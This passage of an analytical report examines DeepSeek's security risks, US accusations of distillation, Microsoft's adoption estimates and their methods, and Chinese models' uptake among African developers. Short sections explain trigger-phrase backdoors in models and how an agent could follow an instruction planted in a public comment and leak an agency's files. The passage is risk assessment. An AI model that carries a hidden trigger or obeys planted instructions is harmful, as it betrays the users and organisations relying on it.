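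CrowdStrike thought it unlikely that DeepSeek had deliberately trained R1 to write bad code for disfavoured groups. It suggested that training R1 to follow the party's line had led the model to associate the groups' names with negative things, and that these associations affected the code it wrote. CrowdStrike could not confirm this explanation, and said that different words might worsen the output of models from other countries.

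Most organisations will never mention Tibet to a programming tool, but an exile group building a membership database might well do so, and it has more reason than most to fear a break-in. The study is a good reason for such a group to avoid R1, or at least to have a person check the code. It is much weaker evidence about V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released a year and a half after R1.

### Malware and hidden backdoors

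DHS's warning about malware doesn't apply well to the model's weights, because DeepSeek publishes them in a file format that stores no program that would run on loading. A backdoor is more plausible, since a developer could train a model to behave normally until a particular phrase appears in its input, and then to write faulty code or follow an attacker's instructions.

Fist, a policy researcher, told a US House committee in 2025 that developers can build backdoors into AI models "that we have no good way of detecting". He also judged that Chinese models were probably not an acute threat to national security as long as people used them only in chatbots. Hartford's network test would miss a backdoor if the model had not yet received the phrase that triggers it.

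None of the tests found a deliberate backdoor. CrowdStrike's results look a little like one, since certain words made the code worse, but the company did not think DeepSeek had intended this. DHS is right that a backdoor is possible, as it is in any model whose training outsiders cannot inspect, including American ones. The main difference is that Beijing could pressure DeepSeek to add one.

The hijacking results are a better public reason to remove copies of DeepSeek's models from American servers, though how good a reason depends on what the software can do. For example, a program that summarises public comments on a regulation might follow an instruction someone planted in a comment. At worst, this would produce a bad summary if the program can only write summaries, but it could cause a serious leak if the program can also send emails and open the agency's files.

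### The accusation that DeepSeek copied American models

On 8 September 2026 the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of improving their models with material extracted from American ones. The other five were Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI, according to WaterISAC's *China-Based AI Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), which summarises the agencies' advisory, AA26-251A. RANE's *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Companies of Distillation* (2026) noted that the most serious accusations were against DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

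The method is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. For example, a company might ask a strong model a million programming questions and train its own model to imitate the answers. According to MeriTalk, the agencies said the six companies had extracted billions of tokens through millions of interactions since at least late 2024, targeting versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok.

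The agencies accepted that distillation is a legitimate technique in itself, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*. DeepSeek openly used it in January 2025 to make small models from R1's answers. The agencies objected that the companies had misused accounts, disguised where their requests came from and evaded the American companies' controls. They thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this.

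CyberScoop quoted the advisory's claim that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy. The reported quantities neither prove nor disprove this. Developers train large models on trillions of tokens, so a few billion could not replace that initial training, but they could matter a great deal in the later stages, when a developer teaches a model to reason, write code and use tools. The total also covers all six companies, so it does not show how much DeepSeek took.

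If the distillation accusation is true, the main victims are the American companies, which paid to develop abilities that competitors then copied cheaply. It makes little difference to users, because distillation does not send any more of their text to China or by itself make a model easier to hijack. It may justify lawsuits, trade measures or better controls on American services, but it is a weak reason to delete the app from civil servants' phones.

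Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, connected distillation with quality in an April 2026 memo. He wrote that companies that build on "such fragile foundations" should have little confidence in their models' integrity and reliability, as Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported. A distilled model may well copy a better model's answers without its caution. But users can check for this by testing the model, as CAISI did, and the results matter to them whether or not DeepSeek distilled anything.

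That same week, the State Department told its diplomats to raise the matter with other governments, according to Dawn's *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The Chinese Embassy in Washington denied the accusations that spring, saying that Beijing "attaches great importance to the protection of intellectual property rights", according to TechRadar's *US State Department upgrades AI theft accusations to target China's DeepSeek*.

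Lawfare accepted that the problem was real but found the White House's planned response underwhelming. The plan included sharing information with American companies. An analyst quoted by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, said such beliefs were shaping American policy "whether fully substantiated or not".

### Each risk by route

The table shows how each risk applies to the app, the API, and weights that an organisation runs on its own server. The test results are from 2025 and may not hold for V4.1-Flash.

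| Risk | DeepSeek app | API | Self-run weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese authorities obtain users' text | Possible, but no known public case | Possible, including text from a developer's customers | DeepSeek never receives the text |
| Outsiders obtain data through poor security | Wiz found chats exposed, and DeepSeek closed the database | The same database exposed customers' keys | Depends on the organisation's own security |
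| Device tracking | NowSecure found it in the iPhone app, and Feroot in the web login | Depends on the developer's software | None by DeepSeek |
| Hijacked agents | Limited if the chatbot can only answer questions | Serious if the software can send emails or open files | Just as serious, and CAISI's tests used these weights |
| Help with harmful requests | Possible, though DeepSeek can add filters | Possible, though DeepSeek can add filters | Greatest, because the operator can remove safeguards |
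| Answers that favour Beijing | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless someone retrains the model |
| Insecure code after political words | Possible, but CrowdStrike did not test the app | Possible, but CrowdStrike did not test the API | CrowdStrike found it in R1 |
| Deliberate backdoor | Possible, but no public test has found one | Same as the app | Same as the app, and hard to rule out |
| Distillation of American models | Little direct risk to users | Little direct risk to users | Little direct risk to users |

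## What Microsoft's January 2026 report measured

While Western governments were removing DeepSeek from their own computers, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab was estimating how many people used it elsewhere. Its report, *Global AI Adoption in 2025* (2026), uses two measures that are easy to confuse.

AI diffusion is the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. DeepSeek market share is DeepSeek's share of AI use in a country. If only ten people in a town use AI and five of them use DeepSeek, its market share there is high even though few people use it.

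### The figures

Microsoft estimated that 16.3% of the world's working-age people used generative AI in the second half of 2025, up from 15.1% in the first half. The figure was 24.7% in the Global North and 14.1% in the Global South, Microsoft's groupings of richer and poorer economies. The United Arab Emirates ranked first, at 64%. The United States, where most of the best-known assistants are developed, ranked 24th, at 28.3%.

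DeepSeek's market share was 89% in China, 56% in Belarus, 49% in Cuba and 43% in Russia. It was low in North America and Europe, and minimal in Israel and South Korea, where Microsoft thought established alternatives already met people's needs.

For all other countries, Microsoft's map shows only colour bands, such as 11–15% or 16–20%. The Associated Press gave more exact numbers in *DeepSeek's AI gains traction in developing nations, Microsoft report says*, a story carried by ClickOrlando. It put DeepSeek's market share at about 25% in Iran and 23% in Syria, and at 11% to 14% in many African countries, including Ethiopia, Zimbabwe, Uganda and Niger.

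The Financial Times article *Microsoft warns that China is winning AI race outside the west* (Criddle, 2026) reported higher African figures from the same research, with DeepSeek holding 18% of the market in Ethiopia and 17% in Zimbabwe. Neither news organisation explained the difference, which may come from different versions of the data. Cloud Wars, a technology news site, read the map as showing 11% to 20% across large parts of Africa, which includes both sets of figures.

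Microsoft also estimated that DeepSeek use was two to four times as high in Africa as in other regions. It did not say whether this meant the share of people who use DeepSeek or DeepSeek's share of AI use, and the two measures could differ widely. The comparison must also exclude China or count it as one country among many, because no African country comes near China's 89%.

### From Windows computers to whole countries

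Microsoft cannot see everyone who uses AI. It starts with telemetry, the usage data that software sends back to its maker, mostly from computers and tablets that run Windows. Misra, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Diffusion*, describe how the lab turns this data into an estimate for a whole population. The basic formula is:

AI diffusion = share of Microsoft users who use AI × share of people with a computer × correction for phones

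The researchers get the first number by counting people who visit any AI service on a list that includes ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek. They leave out anyone who spent less than 90 minutes that month using the Microsoft product that supplies the data. This minimum for product use removes people who rarely use the computer it runs on and may do most of their browsing elsewhere.

Many users refuse to share telemetry, particularly in parts of Europe. Where the share of users who agree is below the world average, the researchers combine the country's result with the global one. If users in a country agree at half the average rate, the two figures get equal weight, so a country where 40% of observed users use AI would drop to 30% if the world figure were 20%.

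The researchers then correct for the number of computers and tablets per working-age person. They estimate this by dividing the number of active Windows devices by Windows' share of all computers and tablets, which they take from the web analytics company StatCounter, and then by the working-age population. They rescale the result so that the country with the fewest devices per person gets a factor of 0.1 and one at the 90th percentile gets 1.

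Misra and colleagues chose the minimum of 0.1 because estimates for countries with very few computers would otherwise be unrealistically low. This is sensible, but it means the estimates for the poorest countries depend partly on an assumption.

The last correction is for phone use, which the researchers do not observe directly. They assume that people divide their AI use between phones and computers in the same proportion as their other web use, for which StatCounter has figures. If a country's ratio of phone to computer traffic is more than 1.8 times the regional average, they use the regional average instead. They also subtract an estimate of the people who use AI on both, to avoid counting them twice.

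Suppose 30% of Microsoft users in a country use AI and the country's computer factor is 0.2. Multiplying the two gives an estimate that 6% of working-age people use AI on a computer. If phones generate one and a half times as much web traffic as computers, the method adds 9% for phones, then subtracts 0.54 points for overlap. The result is about 14.5%, most of it from phone use that Microsoft did not observe.

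Microsoft also lists internet access among its corrections. The main formula in the technical paper has no separate step for it, but the researchers also calculate AI use among people who are online.

Some countries have too little data for an estimate of their own. The researchers put Ethiopia and Uganda in an East African group with six other countries and gave all eight the same AI diffusion figure. Niger's figure is also a regional average, but Zimbabwe has its own estimate.

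The researchers warn that telemetry from Russia, Iran and, to some extent, China is limited, so the estimates for those countries may be incomplete. These are three of the countries where DeepSeek's reported market share is highest.

### What "market share" leaves out

Neither the January report nor the technical paper defines market share, though the technical paper explains AI diffusion in detail. Market share could mean DeepSeek's share of all AI users, of visits to AI services or of the time people spend on them.

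DeepSeek's measured share can change considerably depending on what is counted. Suppose 100 people in Harare use AI, of whom 90 use ChatGPT and 30 use DeepSeek, including 20 who use both. DeepSeek reaches 30% of AI users. But if Microsoft divided DeepSeek's users by the sum of every assistant's users, the share would be 30 out of 120, or 25%. If it counted visits, one student who opened DeepSeek fifty times a month would count as much as fifty people who tried it once.

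DeepSeek's 89% share in China also depends on which services Microsoft counted. Misra and colleagues list 19, including Baidu's ERNIE Bot and Alibaba's Tongyi Qianwen but not ByteDance's Doubao, one of the most popular chatbots in China. If Microsoft used the same list for the January report, the 89% figure leaves out one of DeepSeek's biggest rivals.

In Africa, phones are probably a greater source of error. The list includes Meta AI's website, but data from Windows browsers would miss questions people ask Meta's assistant in WhatsApp on their phones, which could make DeepSeek's share look too high. The share could also look too low. The Associated Press reported that DeepSeek's prevalence often coincided with its being the default chatbot on Chinese-made phones, and a measure based on computers would capture that use poorly.

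The Financial Times' chart of the ten countries with the largest market shares raises another doubt. It lists Ethiopia and Eritrea separately, with Zimbabwe between them, so Microsoft evidently estimated a market share for each. Yet both countries belong to the East African group, for which the researchers said they had too little data to estimate each country's AI diffusion. It may be easier to measure how AI users divide among assistants than how many people use AI at all, but Microsoft did not explain why the data was good enough to estimate market shares but not diffusion.

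### How many people use DeepSeek

Multiplying DeepSeek's market share by AI diffusion gives a rough estimate of the share of working-age people who use DeepSeek. The diffusion figures below come from the tables at the end of Microsoft's January report.

| Country | AI diffusion, late 2025 | DeepSeek market share | Working-age people who use DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16.3% | 89% | 14.5% |
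| Russia | 8.0% | 43% | 3.4% |
| Zimbabwe | 7.6% | 11–14% (Associated Press) or 17% (Financial Times) | 0.8–1.3% |

By this estimate, about one in seven working-age people in China uses DeepSeek, compared with one in 29 in Russia and roughly one in 100 in Zimbabwe. The estimated share is 4.7% in Belarus and 3.0% in Cuba.

The calculation assumes that market share means the share of AI users who use DeepSeek, and that phone users choose assistants in the same proportions as computer users. It also assumes that both figures cover the same period, which is uncertain because Microsoft labels its diffusion figures by half-year, while the Associated Press described them as covering three months.

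Doubao's absence from the list matters less here than for the 89% figure. Leaving out a rival overstates DeepSeek's share of AI users but understates their total number, so the two errors roughly cancel when multiplied. Poor telemetry from China and Russia could still distort both figures.

Even if DeepSeek's market share is several times higher in Africa than in Europe, Africans may be no more likely than Europeans to use it. In Germany, 28.6% of working-age people used AI in late 2025. If DeepSeek had 4% of the German market, about 1.1% of working-age Germans would use it, roughly the same proportion as in Zimbabwe.

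### Whether DeepSeek narrows the gap

The Associated Press wrote in one story that the gap in AI adoption between developing and advanced economies was widening and that DeepSeek's growth could narrow it. Microsoft also reported a growing divide, but thought that DeepSeek had "clearly lowered entry barriers for millions" and that the next billion AI users might come from the Global South.

Microsoft has published two more reports since then. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026), from May, put the gap at 12.1 percentage points. The September report put second-quarter adoption at 28.8% in the North and 16.2% in the South, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026), which implies a gap of 12.6 points.

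| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The adoption gap between North and South, in percentage points, has grown with each measurement, so DeepSeek has not closed it. But the ratio between the two has barely changed. Microsoft was comparing percentage points when it wrote in January that adoption grew almost twice as fast in the North. Relative to its starting level, adoption grew by about 8% in both the North and the South in the second half of 2025.

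DeepSeek could have limited the gap even though the gap widened. In a hypothetical country, AI diffusion rose from 7% to 7.6% in the second half of 2025, but would have reached only 7.2% without DeepSeek. The country's distance from the Northern average grew from 15.9 percentage points to 17.1, but would have grown to 17.5 without DeepSeek.

Determining whether this happened would require knowing how many DeepSeek users would otherwise have used another assistant and how many would have used none. Microsoft's figures do not show this, but they do limit how large the effect could be. Even if every DeepSeek user in Zimbabwe would otherwise have gone without AI, adoption there would be only about one percentage point lower without DeepSeek, compared with the 17-point gap between Zimbabwe and the Northern average in late 2025.

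DeepSeek may have had a much larger effect in China. Misra and colleagues found that China's AI diffusion, measured as a three-month average, rose from 8% to 20% after DeepSeek released R1, and they attributed the rise to DeepSeek. Microsoft's regional averages imply that about four-fifths of the world's working-age people live in what it calls the Global South, which must therefore include China. China has nearly a quarter of the working-age people in that group, so a 12-point rise there would add almost three points to the Global South's average.

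This would be a substantial narrowing, but Microsoft's series on the gap cannot show it because it has no figure from before R1's release in January 2025. Its first figure covers the first half of that year. The Chinese figures are also hard to reconcile. The technical paper's main table gives China 15.4% for the first half of 2025, not 20%, probably because it averages in months before R1's release. Microsoft's later figures are 16.3% for late 2025 and 16.4% for early 2026, which suggests either that use fell after the initial surge or that the two calculations are not comparable.

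Growth since mid-2025 gives the theory only mixed support. By early 2026, the share of the population using AI had risen by 31% in Iran, 28% in Belarus and 25% in Russia, all among the fifteen fastest increases in the world. DeepSeek may well have contributed in all three. But the fastest increase, 43%, was in South Korea, where hardly anyone uses DeepSeek. In China, where DeepSeek is strongest, the share rose by only about 6%, compared with a world average of 18%.

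A free chatbot such as DeepSeek saves users a subscription fee but leaves some of the main obstacles in place, including limited internet access and digital skills. Microsoft reported that only 48.2% of people in the Global South had basic digital skills and 65.7% had internet access, compared with 90.1% in the North. Misra and colleagues found that in 15 countries with especially low internet access, 23% of people who were online used AI, slightly more than the 20% average elsewhere. In Zambia, 34% of people online used AI, but only 12% of the working-age population did.

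Neither the May report nor IT之家's summary of the September report contains a new figure for DeepSeek's market share. The January estimates, which describe 2025, therefore seem to be Microsoft's latest. They cannot show whether DeepSeek kept its users in Africa after its rivals released newer models, or whether V4 and V4.1-Flash attracted more.

### Kenya at 97.5% and at 8.7%

Estimates of AI use can depend heavily on the method, as Kenya's figures show. Capital FM Kenya's *Kenya ranks first globally on AI usage* (August 2026) reported that 97.5% of the country's internet users aged 16 and above used AI. Microsoft's figure for early 2026 was 8.7%, which put Kenya in the bottom quarter of its list. Whitehead (2026) presented both figures together in *Kenya Records World's Highest AI Usage at 97.5%*.

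The higher number comes from a survey of more than 240,000 people in 54 countries by GWI, a market research company. The survey counted anyone who had used at least one AI tool in the past month, according to ITWeb Africa's *Kenya tops global AI usage rankings*. It covered only people who were online, whereas Microsoft's figure is a share of all working-age people, online or not.

Microsoft's technical paper put AI use in Kenya at 7.8% of all working-age people and 21.7% of those online, which implies that about 36% were online. If 97.5% of that group used AI, they would make up about 35% of the working-age population. Counting only people online therefore accounts for much of the gap between 97.5% and 7.8%, but 35% is still more than four times Microsoft's figure.

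The two studies also count different things as AI. According to Reframed's *South Africa’s AI adoption is outpacing the continent*, the survey included the AI summaries that appear above Google search results, so someone who has never opened a chatbot could count as an AI user. Microsoft counts visits to particular services, which is much more relevant to DeepSeek.

Microsoft probably misses many Kenyans who use chatbots. Omboki cites figures from Kenya's communications regulator showing that 97.6% of users rely on smartphones, while laptops account for only about 5%. Microsoft's estimate for Kenya is therefore based on a small and probably unusual group, such as office workers and students with their own computers, plus an assumption about everyone else's phone use.

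The methods also produce different rankings. The survey found that 93.6% of internet users in Indonesia used AI, compared with 62.8% in the United Kingdom, according to Maputo Fast Forward's *Kenya tops global ranking for Artificial Intelligence use*. Indonesia still leads after a correction for people who are offline. In Microsoft's data, Indonesia's AI diffusion is a third of the United Kingdom's.

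This uncertainty also affects any estimate of DeepSeek's users. If DeepSeek had 10% of the Kenyan market, it would reach under 1% of working-age Kenyans by Microsoft's count, or about 3.5% using the survey's much broader category. The true figure could be between the two, but the survey's figure is a poor basis for counting chatbot users because it includes people who have only used search summaries.

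### Microsoft's interest and an African objection

Microsoft sells an assistant, Copilot, and has invested heavily in OpenAI, so it competes with DeepSeek in the market it is measuring. It banned its employees from using DeepSeek in 2025. The Associated Press noted the company's interest in wider AI adoption. Juan Lavista Ferres, the lab's chief data scientist, replied that his group looks at the subject more broadly.

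Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, used the findings to argue for public financing. He told the Financial Times that Chinese subsidies let DeepSeek and other Chinese companies undercut American ones on price. He said that private money alone would not be enough to compete, and that African countries would need development banks or lending facilities to help build data centres and subsidise electricity. Microsoft could benefit from such spending, and it can cite DeepSeek's rapid growth to argue for it.

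This does not mean that Microsoft invented the figures. Much of what it published is unflattering to the American industry, including the United States' 24th place. Microsoft also published its diffusion estimates by country and described how it calculates them. Misra and colleagues compared their results with Google searches for "ChatGPT". Search interest was exceptionally high in Sri Lanka, Peru, Nepal, Pakistan and Panama, which they took as support for their finding that people in many developing countries are keen to use AI. The comparison does little to confirm the estimates, because they put all of these countries except Panama below the world average.

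All of this concerns AI use in general. Microsoft has not published how it defines or measures DeepSeek's market share, and outsiders cannot examine the telemetry. Readers have to take the DeepSeek figures largely on trust, so Microsoft's commercial interest matters more for them.

Bright Simons, vice-president of IMANI, a think tank in Ghana, went further, telling Criddle that there was no "scientifically rigorous way" to determine whether DeepSeek was pulling ahead in Africa. The conflicting figures for Ethiopia and Zimbabwe support his view, as does the lack of data on phones. These estimates do not reliably show that DeepSeek is more popular in Ethiopia than in Uganda, or what its share is in either country.

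But Simons's objection is weaker against the broad finding that DeepSeek has a larger share of AI use in Africa than in Europe. Microsoft estimated that the share was two to four times as large. To produce that difference alone, its errors would have to greatly overstate DeepSeek's share in Africa or understate it in Europe. This is possible, given how few Africans use Windows computers, but the finding is more plausible than any single country's percentage.

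Simons accepted that DeepSeek's models were attractive. He said that Africans could not afford very expensive systems and would turn to Chinese open models or Meta's Llama, as well as smaller African models such as InkubaLM. Microsoft's method would miss much of that use. If a company in Accra runs DeepSeek's open weights in its own customer service program, its customers never visit DeepSeek's website, so Microsoft does not count them as DeepSeek users.

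## How DeepSeek spread in Africa

Microsoft's estimates for Africa cover people who chat with DeepSeek but not programmers who build products on downloaded models. Programmers have to consider running costs, local languages and control of the software, while a student who wants help with an essay may never compare models. Most reporting on Chinese AI in Africa is about programmers, and much of it concerns Alibaba's Qwen models rather than DeepSeek's.

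### Why people might choose the app

Microsoft's first explanation for DeepSeek's spread in Africa was price. DeepSeek's chatbot is free and requires no credit card or paid upgrade. But ChatGPT and Gemini also have free versions, and DeepSeek is also free in Europe, where few people use it. DeepSeek did have an advantage in January 2025, when it gave everyone a reasoning model while OpenAI reserved its own, o1, for paying customers. OpenAI gave free users a smaller reasoning model before the end of that month.

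Price could still matter indirectly. A German who reaches the daily limit on free ChatGPT can pay for more, but a Zimbabwean without an international bank card may open DeepSeek instead. If this is common, a survey should find that many of DeepSeek's African users also use ChatGPT. Microsoft cites no such survey. It supports its claim about price with a web article comparing the two chatbots.

DeepSeek's presence on Chinese phones is a weaker explanation for its spread. The Associated Press story carried by ClickOrlando reported only that DeepSeek's prevalence "correlated with" its being the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. EMARKETER's *DeepSeek is reshaping AI adoption in the developing world* says that DeepSeek appears preloaded or deeply integrated on some Huawei phones, but gives no figures for Africa. Transsion, a Chinese company whose brands include Tecno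 and Infinix, sells far more phones there than Huawei.

Even a strong correlation across countries would not show that the default setting caused people to use DeepSeek, because Huawei sells well in some places where restrictions on American services give people another reason to choose a Chinese chatbot. A better test would compare people in the same city whose phones came with different assistants. Microsoft does not mention phone defaults in its explanation.

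Microsoft says that Huawei and other Chinese companies promoted DeepSeek through partnerships, outreach and "integration with telecom services", but it names no mobile operator and gives no subscriber numbers. Its source is a Bloomberg article from October 2025, which opens with a Huawei sales presentation to technology executives. This is good evidence that Huawei promoted DeepSeek to businesses, but it does little to explain why a mobile customer would open the app.

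Better support for local languages is unlikely to explain DeepSeek's spread, at least in Uganda. *Sunflower* (Akera, Ouma and colleagues, 2025) compared several large models on translation from 31 Ugandan languages into English. It used chrF, a score from 0 to 1 that measures how many short runs of letters a translation shares with a human one. DeepSeek's chat model scored 0.308, the lowest of the four large commercial models, behind Grok-3 at 0.347, GPT-4o at 0.354 and Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0.408.

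### Huawei's offer to start-ups

Bloomberg's *Why African Startups Are Embracing DeepSeek* reports on a presentation at the Nairobi headquarters of Qhala, a social impact start-up. The speaker was Harrison Li, Huawei Cloud's chief solutions architect for sub-Saharan Africa, according to OODA Loop's *DeepSeek's Surge in Africa Reveals China's AI Power Grab*. Huawei was bundling access to DeepSeek's model with its own services, and Bloomberg describes the two companies as pitching this package against Western competitors such as OpenAI.

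Huawei had begun selling DeepSeek in South Africa some months earlier. At a workshop in Johannesburg in May 2025, its regional cloud president, Rex Lei, told customers that DeepSeek gave countries and companies "the chance to build their own models", according to ITWeb's *Huawei Cloud + DeepSeek set to transform SA organisations* (2025), a company announcement.

DeepSeek publishes its weights, so Huawei can run the model on its own servers and charge for the computing. Huawei does not need to make money from the model itself. A start-up that also stores its customer database with Huawei has a reason to stay even if it later replaces DeepSeek. Tseng quotes Bloomberg as calling the strategy a long-term bid for "customers, soft power and the vast troves of data".

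The effort to get data can succeed with start-ups that rent DeepSeek from Huawei Cloud, but not with those that run the model's weights on their own computers.

Support also draws African developers towards Chinese suppliers. China offers them training, technical help and sometimes free computing power, according to allAfrica's *Les modèles chinois bousculent les géants américains de l'IA sur le continent* (2026), a Radio France Internationale report. A former adviser at Amazon's cloud business said that joining some American AI companies' developer programmes involved a long review, while Chinese companies made support easier to get. 张 (2026) reports this in *中国AI模型在非洲市场获青睐*, a Chinese state newspaper article that draws on an August 2026 report in The New York Times. Funding may also play a part. McLeod (2026) reports in *Africa's start-ups are building on Chinese AI* that Lexi Novitske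 of the investment firm Norrsken22 linked the use of Chinese models to a retreat of American private capital from Africa.

### What the API saves

Suppose a bank in Accra uses a model to draft 100,000 customer replies a month, each 300 tokens long, for a total of 30 million output tokens. The DeepSeek price below is the off-peak rate for V4.1-Flash in late 2026. The other prices date from June 2026 and come from 彼得斯 (2026), *美媒:中国AI技术帮助非洲书写未来*, a Chinese translation of a Foreign Policy article.

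| Model | Price per million output tokens | Monthly cost of the replies |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | $0.60 | $18 |
| Kimi, from the Chinese company Moonshot | about $3.40 | about $102 |
| Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 | $25 | $750 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | $30 | $900 |

The bank also pays for input, the text sent to the model. If each customer's message and the relevant account rules come to 2,000 tokens, DeepSeek would charge another $30 for input, bringing the bank's monthly bill to $48. The American companies also charge for input, so their bills would be higher than the table shows.

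GPT-5.5 costs 50 times as much as DeepSeek for this output. In February, GPT-5.2 cost about 33 times as much per output token as DeepSeek's V3.2-Exp, according to *Why China's Affordable AI Is a Worry for Silicon Valley*. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since June, so the ratio may have changed again.

These comparisons favor DeepSeek because they set it against the most expensive American models. The bank may not need GPT-5.5 to answer a question about a lost card, and in CAISI's tests, the small GPT-5.4 mini was sometimes cheaper than DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Models also use different numbers of tokens to reach an answer, and developers usually pay for the reasoning as well as the reply. The bank would learn more by running a few hundred real messages through each model and comparing the bills.

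### What developers have built

Sentai Simons, a Kenyan entrepreneur, co-developed JibuDocs, which turns paper legal records into a searchable database. His team uses DeepSeek and Qwen, according to Xinhua's *Chinese AI gaining popularity in Kenya for affordability, performance, customization* (2026). Simons used about a million legal files to adapt a Chinese model and spent roughly $25,000 on development and maintenance. He estimated that a commercial service such as Claude would have cost more than $1 million, and described this as the difference between "having a business and not having a business" in Xinhua's *Chinese open-source AI helps African innovators cut costs, develop local solutions* (2026).

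Simons's estimate comes to more than a dollar a file. At Claude Opus 4.7's price in June, a dollar bought 40,000 tokens of output, far more than a summary of one legal file needs, so his figure must include a lot of reading, repeated processing or later use by customers. Neither Xinhua nor 张 breaks it down, and Chinese state media have a stake in the story. A company that runs a model itself pays no fee per token, so the saving is probably real, but the forty-fold difference is a founder's guess.

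Scarce hardware is another reason. Michael Michie, whom Kenya recently appointed as its "responsible AI governor", runs EverseTech, a Kenyan start-up that works on local computing infrastructure. He told Xinhua that most of his clients choose Chinese models because the models need less computing power, and Kenya has few of the specialised chips that run AI. This reason applies more to small models than to DeepSeek's main model, which is very large.

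Some companies use both Chinese and Western models. Curacel, a Nigerian insurance technology company, uses GLM models from China's Zhipu for routine work such as coding, classifying claims and extracting data. It uses Western models for more complex or sensitive tasks, according to allAfrica.

### Uganda's Sunflower model

Ernest Mwebaze, a former Google researcher, leads the best-documented African project built on a Chinese model. Human Progress' *China's AI is surging across Africa* quotes a New York Times passage that presents him as one of thousands of African developers who had turned to Chinese models in a year. His organisation, the Ugandan non-profit Sunbird AI, wanted a model that understood Uganda's 40 or so languages, most of which the large AI companies serve badly or not at all. In October 2025 it released Sunflower, built on Alibaba's Qwen 3, in versions with 14 billion and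 32 billion parameters.

Sunbird kept computing costs low by starting from an existing model. It had to teach the model only Ugandan languages and facts about Uganda, not grammar, arithmetic or English. It gathered out-of-print books, dictionaries, Bible translations and more than 500 hours of talk shows from the radio station Simba FM, and reduced them to about 750 million characters of text. Akera and colleagues then trained the larger model on this text for eight hours on eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, which costs a few hundred dollars at usual rental prices. Collecting the text and paying professional translators to test the result must have cost far more.

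After the training, Sunflower translated 24 of 31 languages more accurately than any other model tested, and its larger version scored 0.435 on translation into English, above Gemini's 0.408. It did much worse than GPT-4o on general knowledge questions in three African languages, answering 41.7% correctly on average, compared with GPT-4o's 64.8%.

Mwebaze told Xinhua that he chose Qwen because it handled Ugandan languages better than the American models he tried, cost less and was easier to customise. The published scores only partly support the first reason. Before Sunbird's training, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen 3 scored 0.192 on average for translation in both directions, while Google's comparable Gemma 3 scored 0.227. Qwen scored higher on BLEU, a measure that compares whole words and phrases, with 2.85 to Gemma's 1.79. Both models translated these languages very poorly. Mwebaze may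 have judged them by how well they learned, since he intended to train them.

Sunbird used Gemma for newer work, which Munga attributes to practical advantages. Google's smaller Gemma models cost about as much to train as Qwen 3 but need less computing power to run. They fit on a phone, and developers can train them on speech as well as text, which matters where many people cannot read. Sunbird has used one in an Android app that runs entirely offline and lets children in Ugandan classrooms ask science questions aloud, according to Sunbird AI's *Sunbird Tutor · Gemma 4 E2B*.

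The Gemma version is a preview release, and its quality varies widely across the 69 African languages it covers, according to Sunbird AI's *Sunflower-Gemma4-E2B*. When transcribing speech, the model made about one error for every six words of Swahili but one for every two words of Luganda. Sunbird AI advises users to have a speaker check the output in the languages the model handles worst.

allAfrica gives a different reason for the change. It reports that Sunflower had given answers favourable to Beijing about China's political system and avoided some sensitive questions, so its developers turned to a Google model for another project. Both accounts could be true, since an organisation can want a smaller model and also be glad to avoid embarrassing answers. But Sunbird did not abandon Chinese models. The list of models published by Sunbird AI includes one built on the newer Qwen 3.5. This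 fits Munga's account better, because a developer worried mainly about Chinese propaganda would have little reason to start again from Qwen.

Sunflower is good evidence that one capable team, Sunbird, chose models by how well they suited each job. It is weaker evidence about DeepSeek, because Sunbird tested DeepSeek for translation but did not build on it. Qwen comes in many small sizes, which is an obvious reason to prefer it for a team that wants to train a model in an afternoon on rented chips.

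### What African governments have done

Australian and American officials removed DeepSeek from government systems, but in Kenya some projects plan to use its technology against telecoms fraud, according to 张. 张's article does not say who runs these projects or whether they would use DeepSeek's API or run the open weights in a Kenyan data centre.

Kenya can run DeepSeek's weights in a data centre at Konza, a planned technology city south-east of Nairobi. The Chinese company Huawei built the centre with the help of Chinese loans, and it provides computing for the Kenyan government. M-Pesa, the country's mobile payment system, also runs on Huawei technology. John Tanui, the principal secretary at Kenya's ICT ministry, said that African countries wanted to use the strengths of both China and the United States without having to pick one.

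Uganda's government has worked with Sunbird since 2023 and promotes Sunflower as "the ChatGPT for Uganda", according to China Media Project. Techsoma reported that Aminah Zawedde, a senior official at Uganda's ICT ministry, imagined a mother in Mbarara asking health questions in Runyankole and a farmer in Masaka getting advice in Luganda. The government has thus backed a public service built on a Chinese model, but not the DeepSeek app.

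Nigeria wanted much the same thing as Uganda, a free model that local engineers could train in local languages, but unlike Uganda it chose an American one. Its first government-backed language model, N-ATLAS, is based on Meta's Llama, which the Lagos start-up Awarri adapted with more than 400 million tokens of text in Yoruba, Hausa, Igbo and Nigerian-accented English, according to Africa Global Politics' *The AI Race in Africa* (2026).

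South Africa signed a memorandum with China in August 2025 on AI research and the use of AI in education, agriculture and public services. The memorandum covers AI in general and is not an approval of DeepSeek.

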